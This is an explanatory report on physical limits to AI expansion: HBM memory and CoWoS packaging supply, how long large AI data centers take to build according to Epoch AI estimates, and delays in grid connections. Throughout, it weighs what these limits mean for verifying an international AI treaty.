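A leading-edge logic chip is useless for large AI models without advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Packaging limited AI chip production in 2023 and 2024, but TSMC expanded its capacity so quickly that supply had nearly caught up with demand by late 2026. By then memory was scarcer, and SK Hynix, the largest maker of HBM, expected the memory shortage to last through 2030.

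### Why a processor needs packaging and stacked memory

TSMC's main packaging process for AI chips is CoWoS, short for "chip on wafer on substrate". TSMC mounts processors and stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) on a silicon wafer that carries only wiring, cuts the wafer into modules and attaches each module to a larger base, the substrate. An ordinary memory module exchanges data with the processor over 64 parallel wires, but an HBM stack uses a thousand or more, which is too many to fit on a circuit board.

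The wires matter most when a company runs a finished language model. The model writes one token, or word fragment, at a time, and for each token the processor has to read the model's weights, the numbers that training has set. This limits how fast the model can answer a single user:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ size of the weights read for each token

If a model has 100 gigabytes of weights and the memory delivers 4,000 gigabytes per second, the limit is 40 tokens per second. With memory a tenth as fast, the limit is four tokens per second, however fast the processor is. Operators partly offset this by serving many users each time they read the weights, but every user's conversation also takes up memory.

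In training, the processor handles thousands of tokens at once, so it does far more calculation each time it reads from memory, and its own speed matters more. But the memory also has to hold intermediate results and the values used to update the weights, and the processor sits idle if these arrive late.

To build a stack, memory makers grind DRAM chips thin, run metal connections vertically through them and bond them on top of one another. Thin chips bend when heated, and one bad layer can spoil the stack. If each layer has a 99 percent chance of working, 89 percent of 12-layer stacks work. If the chance is 97 percent, 69 percent of 12-layer stacks and 61 percent of 16-layer stacks work. According to TechPowerUp, SK Hynix told reporters in 2024 that it was working to control this bending in 16-layer stacks and studying hybrid bonding, which joins the chips without solder.

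HBM also uses three to four times as many wafer resources as standard DRAM, according to a researcher at the market research firm TrendForce quoted in TechRadar's *NAND prices could finally be set to fall*.

### Packaging nearly caught up

In 2023 TSMC announced that it would more than double CoWoS capacity by the end of 2024. In May 2024 the company was still barely meeting demand, according to *TSMC to Expand CoWoS Capacity by 60% Yearly Through 2026* (Shilov, 2024).

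| Year | CoWoS wafers per month at TSMC | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 17,500–20,000 | Half the 2024 figure |
| 2024 | 35,000–40,000 | Press reports that year |
| 2025 | 65,000–80,000 | Forecasts from 2024 |
| 2026 | 120,000–140,000 | Investors' estimate, June 2026 |

The figures for 2024 and 2025 come from TechSpot and TechPowerUp, and the 2026 estimate comes from TrendForce. The 2023 figure is inferred from TechPowerUp's report that capacity was doubling in 2024. None of these is an official count, but TSMC's own statements fit the trend. According to TrendForce, TSMC in May 2026 put CoWoS capacity growth at more than 80 percent a year from 2022 to 2027. That is a little over tenfold in the first four years, while TSMC expected demand for AI accelerator wafers to grow 11-fold.

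Forecasters had trouble keeping up with the growth of TSMC's CoWoS capacity. In late 2024, predictions for 2026 ranged from TechPowerUp's "at least 80,000" wafers a month to TechSpot's 140,000 to 150,000. TrendForce's *TSMC Ramps up CoWoS Capacity across Taiwan* (2024) predicted 90,000. If a negotiator had based a limit on one of the lower forecasts, the limit would have been far off within two years.

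By June 2026, investors expected the gap between supply and demand to shrink from about 20 percent to about 10 percent by the end of the year, and to keep shrinking in 2027. Outside packaging companies were adding capacity for another 50,000 to 60,000 wafers a month.

### The shortage moved to memory

Few people in the industry expected this kind of memory shortage. Evertiq's *Tight DRAM supply to boost DDR5 Contract prices* (2025) reports that in October 2025 TrendForce expected HBM prices to fall in 2026, because three suppliers were competing and buyers had healthy stocks. But HBM shares production capacity with DDR5, the ordinary memory in servers, and DDR5 was becoming scarce. The Korea Herald's *Memory supercycle builds as HBM demand lifts Samsung, SK hynix earnings* reports that one DRAM contract price rose from $3.75 in January 2025 to $19.50 in November.

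By early 2026 memory makers earned more per wafer from DDR5 modules than from HBM, according to Wccftech's *Memory Giants Gain Pricing Power Over AI Firms*. They could therefore tell AI chip companies to pay more for HBM or lose the wafers to DDR5. The shortage, which had seemed limited to HBM, now affected DRAM in general.

In January, Reuters' *SK Hynix speeds up new chip fab opening to meet memory demand* (2026) reported that the memory shortage had slowed data center construction. In April, Samsung's memory chief, Kim Jae-june, said that supply growth would stay limited for the next few years, according to InfoCom's *Συνεχίζεται η έλλειψη μνήμης DRAM λόγω της ζήτησης AI* (2026). By November, Micron had sold 75 percent of its 2027 supply. Leading-edge logic was also in short supply. TrendForce reported that TSMC's 3 nm capacity could not meet demand.

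The size of the memory shortage is uncertain. InfoCom and Maruccia, in *Chipmakers on track to meet only 60% of AI memory demand*, both summarize a Nikkei Asia report. InfoCom applies the estimate that suppliers will meet 60 percent of demand to the whole memory market, while Maruccia applies it to HBM at the end of 2027. Both say that output growth of 12 percent a year would be enough to meet demand. But two years of that growth would raise output by only about a quarter, and suppliers that meet 60 percent of demand would have to raise output by two-thirds to close the gap.

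Prices are a clearer sign of the shortage. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimated that memory and storage chips would take 47 percent of the large cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68 percent in 2027, with total capital spending growing by half between the two years. If so, their capital spending on everything else, including processors, buildings and power, would fall by about 9 percent in 2027.

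### Will it last through 2030?

SK Hynix's chief executive, Kwak Noh-Jung, said in August 2026 that he expected the shortage to last through the end of 2030, according to a Reuters report in The Korea Times, *SK hynix to start US AI chip output in 2029* (2026). A month earlier, he had told Yang and Li that demand would exceed his company's supply beyond 2030 (*SK Hynix CEO sees worst memory shortage in 2027*).

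Kwak sells memory, and he can charge more for it if buyers believe it will stay scarce. Acer's chairman accused memory makers of exaggerating the shortage to protect their margins, according to Tom's Hardware's *Memory shortage could ease years earlier than RAM makers claim*. Kwak's best evidence is that long-term agreements cover more than half of SK Hynix's capacity for 2027 and 2028, as Ganglani (2026) reports in *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*. The agreements support his forecast of a shortage through 2028 but are little evidence of one in 2029 and 2030.

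Memory makers have tended to expand together when prices were high and then produce too much, and SK Hynix made an operating loss as recently as 2023. In *There Are No Signs of a Memory Downturn* (Lee, 2026), Kwak argues that this pattern will weaken. He reasons that companies had to guess at demand when memory was a commodity, but HBM makers design each generation with their customers and know earlier what those customers will buy. TechInsights' *The Chip Insider* agrees in part, calling the market less cyclical than before but still fundamentally cyclical.

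A glut is still plausible. South Korea plans to double its memory capacity within five years, and several large fabs are due to open from 2027 on. In late November TrendForce forecast that prices for ordinary DRAM would level off in the second half of 2027 and fall from the first quarter of 2028. UDN's *TrendForce：兩因素影響2028年DRAM合約價走跌風險升溫* gives a pessimistic scenario in which prices start falling a quarter earlier. UBS expected DRAM to remain undersupplied until at least the second quarter of 2028.

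TrendForce's forecasts are also uncertain. TrendForce first predicted that ordinary DRAM prices would rise 8 to 13 percent in the last quarter of 2025, then raised this to 18 to 23 percent, and soon afterwards to 45 to 50 percent. Its 2028 forecast also depends partly on weaker demand, for instance if US policy slows data center construction. If the wider market eased and ordinary DRAM became cheaper, memory makers would have a reason to move wafers back to HBM, which could then become plentiful fairly quickly.

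A shortage through 2027 therefore looks likely. By 2028 it could go either way, and the 2030 date is mostly a seller's forecast.

### What it takes to add capacity

According to TrendForce, packaging capacity costs less per unit to add than leading-edge logic capacity because packaging lines need no EUV machines. TSMC also got buildings quickly by buying a plant in Tainan from the display maker Innolux in 2024. It expected small-scale production there by the end of 2025.

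But packaging is quick only for a company that already has the skills and a suitable site. In 2024, SK Hynix announced a plant in Indiana to stack and package HBM from Korean wafers. It originally planned to start mass production in the second half of 2028, according to the South China Morning Post's *SK Hynix plans to spend US$4 billion on first US chip plant*. It broke ground in August 2026 and now expects volume production in the third quarter of 2029. On that schedule, volume production will start three years after groundbreaking and more than five years after the announcement, about as long as a new leading-edge fab takes.

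Memory fabs take longer to build than packaging lines and are closer to logic fabs in this respect. CSIS's *AI Has a Memory Problem* puts the cost of a new one at $15–20 billion. CIGI's *From AI Data Centres to Your Next Smartphone* says a memory fab takes at least two years to build and equip. Chey Tae-won, chairman of SK Hynix's parent group, told reporters in June that a fab on a new site takes more than five years, according to Tom's Hardware. The two estimates probably use different start and end points. Buying an existing plant can save time here as well. Micron bought one in Taiwan from Powerchip and expected output from the second half of 2027.

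SK Hynix is also a good test of whether money can speed up fab construction. In the third quarter of 2026 it made an operating profit of 83.3 trillion won ($62 billion), about twice the minimum it planned to spend on capacity in the whole year, yet it had brought the opening of its next big fab forward by only three months, to February 2027. This is partly a choice, as the company planned to return 100 trillion won to shareholders, much of it from one-off investment gains, and an analyst told Tom's Hardware that chipmakers are "very concerned about overcapacity". A government willing to accept losses in the next glut could start more fabs at once, but it would still have to wait for each one to be built.

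### Substitutes for CoWoS and HBM

Intel offers another packaging method, EMIB, which connects chips through small silicon bridges in the substrate instead of one large silicon layer. With EMIB and the outside packagers as alternatives, packaging is fairly easy to replace.

Replacing the memory is harder. SK Hynix had 58 percent of HBM revenue in the first quarter of 2026, and Samsung and Micron had 21 percent each, so a customer that leaves one supplier has only two others. Designers can use older or simpler memory, such as the GDDR7 in graphics cards, but MegaObzor's *Дефицит оперативной памяти будет сохранен до конца 2026 года* reports that GDDR7 was also short because AI chips already drove most of the demand. AI companies can also outbid makers of phones and computers for DRAM, as they can for logic wafers, but there is less DRAM left to take. CSIS cites a projection that data centers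 would use about 70 percent of the world's memory output in 2026. Even if data centers took all of it, their supply would grow by only 43 percent.

### Export controls and Chinese memory

In December 2024 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began requiring licenses for HBM exports to China, including HBM made abroad with US technology. The rule covers stacks that deliver more than 2 gigabytes per second per square millimeter. A stack that delivers 800 gigabytes per second from 110 square millimeters delivers about 7 per square millimeter, so faster new generations also exceed the limit. The rule doesn't cover HBM already packaged with a processor. Separate rules cover those processors, and any sale the US government allows includes the memory.

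In November 2026, BIS issued a rule requiring a license for chips that will give Chinese companies remote access to large amounts of computing power from data centers anywhere in the world. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, the data center rule excludes category 3A090.c, the entry for separate HBM stacks. The 2024 rule therefore remains the main US limit on memory itself. BIS also tightened the terms for outside packagers that handle advanced chips, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains, so packagers now do some of the enforcement.

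Chinese suppliers have almost no share of the world HBM market, since the shares of the three leading suppliers add up to 100 percent after rounding. Huawei announced in 2025 that its next AI processors would use HBM of its own design, but the announcement doesn't show how many stacks it can make. CXMT, China's main DRAM maker, lacks EUV machines and has to expose wafers repeatedly, which The Korea Herald says has put it under financial pressure.

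CXMT hopes to make denser memory with a layout called 4F². A memory cell usually takes up six squares the size of the smallest printable feature. A 4F² cell takes up four, so the same lithography could fit 50 percent more cells on a chip. Yicai's *机构：需求能见度低、供应链转趋保守，2028年DRAM合约价走跌风险升温* (2026) links to reports that CXMT was close to using the layout for high-end server memory, and that a senior Micron executive saw no workable way to shrink it after 20 years of research. Micron competes with CXMT, so it has a reason to be doubtful, but it has also tried the layout itself. Even if the layout works, CXMT would still have to master stacking.

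CXMT could affect the shortage before then. If phone and computer makers bought more Chinese DRAM, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron could use more of their wafers for HBM.

### Shorter-lived than EUV?

Packaging is a much shorter-lived chokepoint than EUV. TSMC increased its packaging capacity six- to eightfold in three years, and other companies can do the same work.

Evidence from 2026 is mixed on whether the memory shortage will end before the shortage of ASML's machines. ASML expects to fall short of demand through 2028. TrendForce expects memory supply to ease at the start of that year, but Kwak expects memory to stay scarce for two years longer than the machines. A shortage of machines can also prolong the memory shortage, because memory makers accounted for 46 percent of ASML's equipment sales in the third quarter of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion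 quarter*.

ASML's monopoly on EUV machines should still outlast the three HBM makers' control of the HBM market. Memory makers use EUV only for the most critical layers, and Chinese companies can use repeated DUV exposures instead, at a higher cost. China could plausibly make useful amounts of HBM years before it has a working EUV industry, especially through a government project that doesn't need to make a profit.

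A treaty that requires meters on chips would take at least five and a half to eight years to put them in place, so even a memory shortage that lasted through 2030 would probably end first. Requiring HBM makers to report every stack they sell would work with or without a shortage, as long as nearly all HBM came from companies whose governments had joined the treaty.

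## Does it still take years to build an AI data center?

Companies can now get the first building of a large site running in less than a year, and xAI once did it in about four months. Sites that can draw a gigawatt take longer. The fastest took about 15 months, and other large American sites have taken, or will probably take, two to five years.

### How Epoch AI times a build

Companies announce their data centers but often leave out when each part will run. Epoch AI works out the dates from satellite images, permits and company statements, and looks for three milestones:

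- Construction starts when someone visibly clears land or begins to build.
- The site first operates when there is a sign that it draws power or runs computers, such as a finished building with cooling and power equipment in place.
- The site reaches one gigawatt when all its buildings together, including their cooling, can draw that much. Other buildings may still be under construction.

First operation is the hardest of these to see from above. Epoch AI assumes by default that it comes 150 days after the roof is complete, because workers still have to finish the interior, install the racks and connect the network. If the cooling or power equipment is still missing by then, Epoch AI waits until it appears. At Abilene, analysts also looked at how many cars were parked beside each building and how neatly.

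To estimate a site's power, analysts usually identify the cooling equipment and calculate how much heat it can remove. This gives the IT power, which is the power for the computing hardware alone. *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, an Epoch AI ranking, explains the step from there to the whole site:

facility power = IT power × 1.2 to 1.4

Epoch AI assumes that a site's total power is 1.2 times its IT power for companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 times for most others, unless it has better information about the site. A one-gigawatt site therefore has roughly 710 to 830 megawatts of IT power.

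The cooling estimate can be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, depending on how fast the fans run. It was almost exact in the two cases where Epoch AI knew the true cooling capacity. About 80 percent of the IT power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so a site listed at 1,000 megawatts probably has between 700 and 1,400. Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana has no external cooling equipment to measure, so Epoch AI relies on roofs, generators and permits there.

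The dates can be wrong too. On 17 April 2026 Epoch AI reported that four of Abilene's eight buildings were probably operating. Five days later Oracle, which owns the chips, said that 200 megawatts were running, enough for only two buildings. Epoch AI then moved its date for the other two to late May.

### Build times at six large sites

The table compares Epoch AI's projections in *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) with its latest estimates. The dates come from its logs for *Colossus 1*, *Colossus 2*, *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*, *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* and *Meta Hyperion*. The latest gigawatt dates come from applying the ratios above to the IT power in those logs. Months in brackets are counted from the start of construction.

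| Site | Construction began | First operation | One gigawatt, as projected in November 2025 | One gigawatt, latest estimate | Latest IT power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus, Tennessee | April 2024 | August 2024 (4) | None | None | 340 MW |
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | February 2025 | October 2025 (8) | February 2026 (12) | Reached by June 2026 (15) | 1,246 MW |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | February 2024 | June 2025 (16) | January 2026 (23) | Reached by March 2026 (25) | 1,037 MW |
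| Abilene, Texas | May 2024 | September 2025 (16) | July 2026 (26) | Probably reached in November 2026 (29) | 824 MW |
| Fairwater, Wisconsin | July 2023 | April 2026 (33) | September 2027 at the latest (50) | Projected for February 2027 to May 2028 (43–58) | 369 MW |
| Hyperion, Louisiana | December 2024 | Projected for January 2028 (36) | January 2028 (36) | Projected for January 2028 (36) | 0 MW |

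The power figure for Colossus 2 comes from Epoch AI's database, which it revised on 23 November 2026. Earlier that month Epoch AI still listed the site at 946 megawatts, behind New Carlisle.

xAI's 122 days for the first Colossus depend on where the count stops. The site had about 25,000 H100-equivalents running after 109 days and 100,000 after 131, according to Epoch AI's data on record-holding sites. Either way it was far quicker than the two years that xAI was reportedly told to expect. The whole project took less time than the 150 days that Epoch AI allows between roof and operation, so that rule would give the wrong date for a project that starts with a roof.

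Most of the projected dates for reaching a gigawatt were too early. New Carlisle was about two months late, and Colossus 2 and Abilene were about four months late. Epoch AI expected Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio to reach a gigawatt in May 2026, but in late November it had 676 megawatts of IT power, which is slightly under a gigawatt in total at the usual ratio of total power to IT power. The delays are short compared with the build times.

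Other forecasts for Colossus 2 were further off. Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed* cites SemiAnalysis, which found that xAI had reached 200 megawatts in six months, compared with about 15 months for rival projects. SemiAnalysis thought xAI might reach a gigawatt three months later. In January 2026 Musk announced that the site was the first gigawatt training cluster, but Epoch AI's images showed only about 350 megawatts of cooling, according to 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*. Musk also promised 1.5 gigawatts by April, but Epoch AI now expects the site to reach that capacity in February 2027.

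Companies and journalists can make a build look faster by counting from a later start date. DataCenterNews' *AWS's $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic's AI growth* (2025) reports that construction at New Carlisle began in September 2024 and that seven buildings were running within seven months. Epoch AI counts from February 2024, when images first showed land being cleared, and gets 16 months for the same seven buildings. Comparing a build with its schedule can also make it look faster than it was. w.media's *Microsoft's US$ 3.3 billion Wisconsin data center goes live ahead of schedule* reported good progress at Fairwater, where the first building had taken 33 months.

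### How the fastest builders saved time

xAI put the first Colossus in a former Electrolux building, which spared it the foundations, the walls and the roof. At Colossus 2 it cleared land next to another existing building. By early September 2025, little more than six months later, it had installed 121 chillers outside, enough for about 200 megawatts.

Where no suitable building exists, a company can put up a lighter structure than a normal data center. Meta has used what Data Center Frontier's *Meta’s Dual-Track Data Center Strategy* (2025) calls rapid deployment tents. These take less time to put up than a concrete hall, but the racks inside need just as much power and cooling.

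Most large sites save more time by working on many buildings at once. At Abilene, each building takes about 16 months from land clearing to operation. The developer, Crusoe, overlapped the work and took about 29 months for all eight, which would have taken more than ten years one after another. At New Carlisle, Amazon started operating its first seven buildings together in June 2025, four more in December and another five in March 2026.

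xAI also avoided waiting for a permanent power supply. It set up gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi, possibly because approval was quicker there, and connected large batteries to the site. In early September 2025 the chillers were in place but the turbines were not fully connected. The first cluster started about six weeks later, so temporary power was probably one of the last things xAI was waiting for.

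Some of these methods are easier to repeat than others. Any company with enough workers and equipment can overlap the construction of its buildings, but few empty factories can take hundreds of megawatts. Temporary turbines also bring legal risks. In April 2026 the NAACP, a civil rights organization, and two environmental groups sued over xAI's turbines, alleging that the company ran them without permits. In May the NAACP asked for an emergency order to shut them down. xAI replied that its data centers "cannot currently function" without them, according to Cleanview, which tracks energy and data center projects.

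### Late, smaller and cancelled projects

Fairwater's schedule slipped as its design changed. In November 2025, Epoch AI projected that the site would have four buildings and 3.3 gigawatts of facility power by late 2027 (*Microsoft’s Fairwater data center will use more power than Los Angeles*, 2025). By May 2026, Microsoft was preparing the ground for nine further buildings instead of those in the original design, and Epoch AI now expects the site to be complete in May 2028.

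A data center can take a long time to start operating after its shell is finished. At Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana, two buildings had roofs by April 2026, and much of the cooling was already installed. The 150-day rule alone would put first operation in September 2026. Epoch AI instead uses Meta's 2028 date for the first phase, even though it expects new power stations to be serving the site by December 2026. Meta also speaks of a 5-gigawatt cluster, but Epoch AI has found no concrete evidence that the Louisiana site alone will reach that size.

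Stargate, the $500 billion project of OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank, gives a broader sample. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) found activity at seven American sites in April 2026, with a combined planned capacity of over 9 gigawatts. Only Abilene was operating. Construction at five of the others began between the third quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, and Epoch AI expected all five to be complete in the last quarter of 2028, about three years later. The first buildings should be ready much sooner. SB Energy, a SoftBank subsidiary, was due to deliver one in Milam County, Texas, by October 2026, after about a year of work, though the tenant may still have to install computers after delivery.

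The seventh site, in Lordstown, Ohio, is mainly a factory for servers and data center equipment. The town has since banned future data centers, and residents near the Michigan site have opposed that project. Local opposition can therefore rule out a location, but a company with several options can often build elsewhere.

Cancelling a plan does not always reduce computing capacity. OpenAI dropped its plan to expand Abilene to 2.1 gigawatts and decided to put the extra capacity elsewhere. Microsoft took over the neighboring 900-megawatt project with Crusoe. Crusoe also scaled back Goodnight, another Texas project, from seven buildings to three or four, but in June 2026 Epoch AI still expected it to become the world's largest AI data center in 2027.

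Labor could limit construction when many companies build at once. Abilene had around 3,000 workers on site in July 2025. If the five other large Stargate sites each needed that many at the same time, they would employ 15,000 people, and Stargate is only one project among many. The logs rarely include reasons for delays, so it is unclear whether a lack of workers has already delayed any of these sites.

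### A pause at the top

The size of the largest data center may grow more slowly for a while. In June 2026, Cottier concluded in *The record for computing capacity in a single data center has doubled* (2026) that no site would be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. Epoch AI's data at the time showed Colossus 2 reaching 1.1 million H100-equivalents in July 2026 and Goodnight reaching 2 million in October 2027. At its earlier pace of doubling every seven months, the record would reach about 4.9 million by then.

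The pause has already been milder than that. By late November 2026, Colossus 2 had grown to about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI expected it to reach 1.8 million in early 2027. After Goodnight, two sites with around 3.5 million H100-equivalents or more are due between November 2027 and January 2028. Most of the sites in the table above were late, so those dates may slip too, which would lengthen the pause.

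Total capacity can keep growing in the meantime because most of it is at other sites. By mid-June 2026, 13 Google sites in Epoch AI's data together had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, more than Colossus 2 was about to have. The largest had only 310,000. Google can add to all 13 without setting a record for capacity at a single site.

### Horinger and other sites outside the United States

Huawei's data center in Horinger, in the Chinese region of Inner Mongolia, has grown much more slowly than American sites such as Colossus 2, which had 239 megawatts in less than eight months. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, workers began clearing land in October 2023, and the first building was operating 20 months later, in June 2025. Analysts dated the start of operation partly from the colored streaks that moving cooling-tower fans leave in satellite images. By August 2026, three buildings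 had about 170 megawatts of IT power and 81,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI expects the site to reach 351 megawatts in February 2028, more than four years after work began.

Epoch AI reported on 6 November 2026 that Horinger had 7 percent of Colossus 2's computing capacity. With the later figure for Colossus 2, the share is closer to 5.5 percent. Horinger's share of IT power is higher, about 14 percent of Colossus 2's, because xAI's Nvidia chips provide about two and a half times as much computing per megawatt as Huawei's Ascend chips. A treaty that compared the United States and China only in megawatts would therefore overstate China's share of computing capacity.

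Horinger's slow growth is more likely due to Huawei's limited supply of chips than to an inability to build data centers quickly in China. Reports say that about 76 percent of racks in the area around Horinger are occupied, so there seems to be room for more chips. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026, and that this ratio will fall to 11 by 2028. China also has a larger site than Horinger, Alibaba's data center in Zhangbei, which had about 130,000 H100-equivalents in January 2026.

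Data centers have grown faster in countries that can buy foreign chips. DayOne's Nusajaya site in Malaysia went from about 34,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 to 280,000 in January 2026. OpenAI's Stargate site in the United Arab Emirates first appears in Epoch AI's data in June 2025. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that the site would reach 250,000 H100-equivalents by December 2026 and 2 million by January 2028. Both projections are much higher than anything Epoch AI expects at Horinger.

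### One fast site or a fast-growing country

A company can build a first cluster of several hundred megawatts at one site within a year. Colossus 2 reached that size in that time, and the first Colossus had 100,000 H100-equivalents in little over four months. None of the sites in the table went from nothing to a gigawatt within a year.

How quickly a whole country can add AI data center capacity depends on how many sites companies can build at once. In late 2025, Epoch AI estimated that American AI data centers were using around 5 gigawatts of power. It projected 20 to 30 gigawatts by late 2027, which would require at least doubling every year. At the $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power that Epoch AI considers typical, the additional 15 to 25 gigawatts would cost $450 to $750 billion.

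Growth may have been even faster than that. By late November 2026, the 99 sites in Epoch AI's database, most of them American, could draw 20.4 gigawatts. This measure is different because the database includes some foreign sites and data centers typically use only 60 to 80 percent of what they could draw, but it also leaves out many smaller sites. Either American capacity was well ahead of the projection, or the original 5 gigawatts was too low.

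Such growth requires money as well as chips and power. Epoch AI calculated in June 2026 that the capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. In August it concluded from a study of Anthropic that financing was still unlikely to be the first thing to stop the expansion. A single site built in 122 days is weak evidence of how fast the industry as a whole can expand, because its owner can draw on chips, equipment and workers that would otherwise have gone to someone else.

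Which of the two matters more depends on what a treaty is supposed to prevent. If it prohibits certain training runs, as the proposals by Miotti and MIRI do, how fast a single site can be built matters more, because a violator needs only one. A cluster as large as the first Colossus, with 100,000 H100s at 30 percent utilization, would pass their limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about nine hours. Data center construction time is therefore a weak safeguard against a government that already has the chips, since it would delay a violation by months rather than years.

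A government could shorten even that delay by preparing the buildings in advance. A gigawatt of server power typically costs $44 billion, of which Epoch AI attributes $30 billion to computing hardware and $14 billion to everything else. A country could therefore build a site with power and cooling but no chips for about a third of the full price, and describe it as an ordinary data center. If it then left the treaty, it would need at most about five months to install and connect the racks, based on Epoch AI's figure of 150 days.

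For a treaty that tries to preserve a balance between countries, national capacity is the better measure. One more Colossus would change the American total by only a few percent, but 20 sites under construction at once could shift the balance within two or three years. Inspectors would have time to notice such a buildup, since most gigawatt sites take two years or more to build. They would have much less time to notice a data center being built in a reused factory. Epoch AI's log for Colossus 2 draws on only five high-resolution satellite images taken over more than a year, and inspectors who looked no more often could miss most of a four-month build.

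## Is electricity a lasting limit?

A company or government with chips and a finished building still needs electricity. In the busiest markets, getting a grid connection often takes four years or more, which is longer than constructing the building. But the wait was much shorter as recently as 2022, and companies that can pay for their own generators have avoided it. In large countries, electricity therefore delays expansion more than it limits it, so it is a weak basis for a rule meant to last.

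### From application to connection

*How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?* (Lovely 2026) defines "time to power" as the time from a developer's first connection request to the day the utility can deliver the agreed megawatts. The utility first studies whether its network can carry the new load. According to CSIS's *Power Access for AI*, utilities plan for the worst case, usually the few hours a year when other customers' demand is also highest. If the network is too weak, the utility plans upgrades and orders transformers and switchgear, the equipment that controls and protects circuits. It then builds the lines and a substation, where transformers lower the voltage for the site. Regulators must approve some of these steps.

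The shell of a US data center typically takes 18 to 24 months to build. In 2022, getting power took 12 to 18 months, so electricity could arrive before the building was ready. The wait for power has since grown, which Lovely attributes to much larger sites and a surge in requests that grid operators can't process quickly. Transformer shortages add to the delay. A contractor who starts without a signed power commitment may finish a building that has no electricity.

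New power plants also have to queue for a grid connection. At the end of 2025, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory counted more than 2,060 gigawatts of US generation and storage projects seeking one. A data center may therefore be delayed because the plant meant to supply it is not yet connected.

### How long the wait is in different places

The often-quoted figure of four years comes from the property firm JLL. Lovely presents it as a US average, but JLL's *2026 Global Data Center Outlook* applies it to "primary data center markets", where demand is concentrated. JLL's *Data center sector enters hyperdrive as Texas prepares to dethrone Virginia* (2025) also gives an average of four years or longer for North America. Area Development cites a lower estimate from CBRE, another property firm, while Rabobank gives a range of up to seven years.

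| Place | Estimated wait for a grid connection |
|---|---|
| Core US markets, CBRE | 2–4 years |
| Primary data center markets, JLL | More than 4 years |
| United States, Rabobank | 3–7 years |
| Northern Virginia, for 100 megawatts | 7 years |
| Scotland | About 3 years |
| Rest of the United Kingdom | Up to 5 years or more |

The British figures come from *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper by Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026). The paper also estimates how long a major operator takes to get from project approval to running chips: 22 months in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. The American figure is half of JLL's four years because it includes sites that generate their own power and mostly reflects states like Texas. It also leaves out early planning, when a company may already be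 in the queue. Individual projects can take much longer. The American company Colt opened a 100-megawatt data center in Mumbai six years after buying the land.

Whether electricity is a lasting limit also depends on the size of the national grid. Epoch AI calculates that one 3.3-gigawatt site, the size Microsoft once planned for Fairwater, would use power equal to about 9 percent of Britain's generation but only 0.5 percent of US generation. Electricity could therefore limit AI in Britain for a long time even if Britain cleared its connection queue.

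### Most requests are not firm projects

A developer that doesn't know which utility will be quickest can apply to several, so queues for grid connections overstate future demand. Texas is the most extreme case. Its main grid operator, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), had about 410 gigawatts of connection requests from large power users in April 2026. By August the total was 474 gigawatts (Walton, 2026, *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause*). The highest demand recorded on the Texas grid is a little over 90 gigawatts.

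In September ERCOT sorted the requests for Batch Zero, its first group study of large users. National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* gives the results:

| ERCOT's decision | Projects | Gigawatts |
|---|---|---|
| Top tier ("base load"), conditionally | 204 | 66.4 |
| Second tier ("studied load") | 158 | 127.9 |
| Excluded from Batch Zero | 373 | 302.2 |

The top tier holds about 13 percent of the gigawatts that ERCOT sorted. Projects excluded from one study may still be built, but Thomas Gleeson, the chair of the state's utility commission, had already said in June that "a lot of that load will not actually come here." A forecast based on the whole queue would be far too high. But the top tier alone equals more than 70 percent of the record peak, so Texas would still need an enormous expansion to serve the projects that ERCOT takes most seriously.

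### Waiting for equipment

A company that leaves the grid queue has to order generators, and some of these are as slow to arrive as a grid connection.

| Equipment | Lead time |
|---|---|
| Fuel cells | 90 days |
| Industrial gas turbines | 18–36 months |
| Combined-cycle gas plant | More than 24 months to commission |
| Large power transformers | 2–4 years |
| Heavy-duty gas turbines | 3–7 years |

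A combined-cycle plant uses the waste heat of a gas turbine to run a steam turbine. The figures for industrial turbines and combined-cycle plants come from the trade magazine Power Systems Design, those for fuel cells and heavy-duty turbines from Rabobank, and the transformer figure from Lovely. None is a manufacturer's delivery promise. Power Systems Design also claims that AI demand has used up equipment supply through the end of the decade, which is hard to reconcile with its figure of 18 to 36 months for an industrial turbine.

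Buyers can still choose among technologies. Rabobank argues that data center companies are choosing equipment based on how soon it can provide power rather than which fuel it uses. A company that needs power quickly can start with fuel cells or smaller turbines and add a large plant or a grid connection later.

### Ways around the queue

Companies already generate power on their own side of the utility's meter on a large scale, which is known as behind-the-meter power. Rabobank counts over 130 gigawatts proposed for US data centers, more than 80 percent of it from gas. These proposals may be as speculative as requests to the grid, but some large buyers have signed contracts. SemiAnalysis (2026) reports that Microsoft had signed for more than 5 gigawatts since the start of the year, including 2.7 gigawatts with the oil company Chevron. Google, long reluctant to burn gas at its sites, was deploying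 930 megawatts of off-grid turbines at one campus and planned 900 megawatts of fuel cells in Wyoming.

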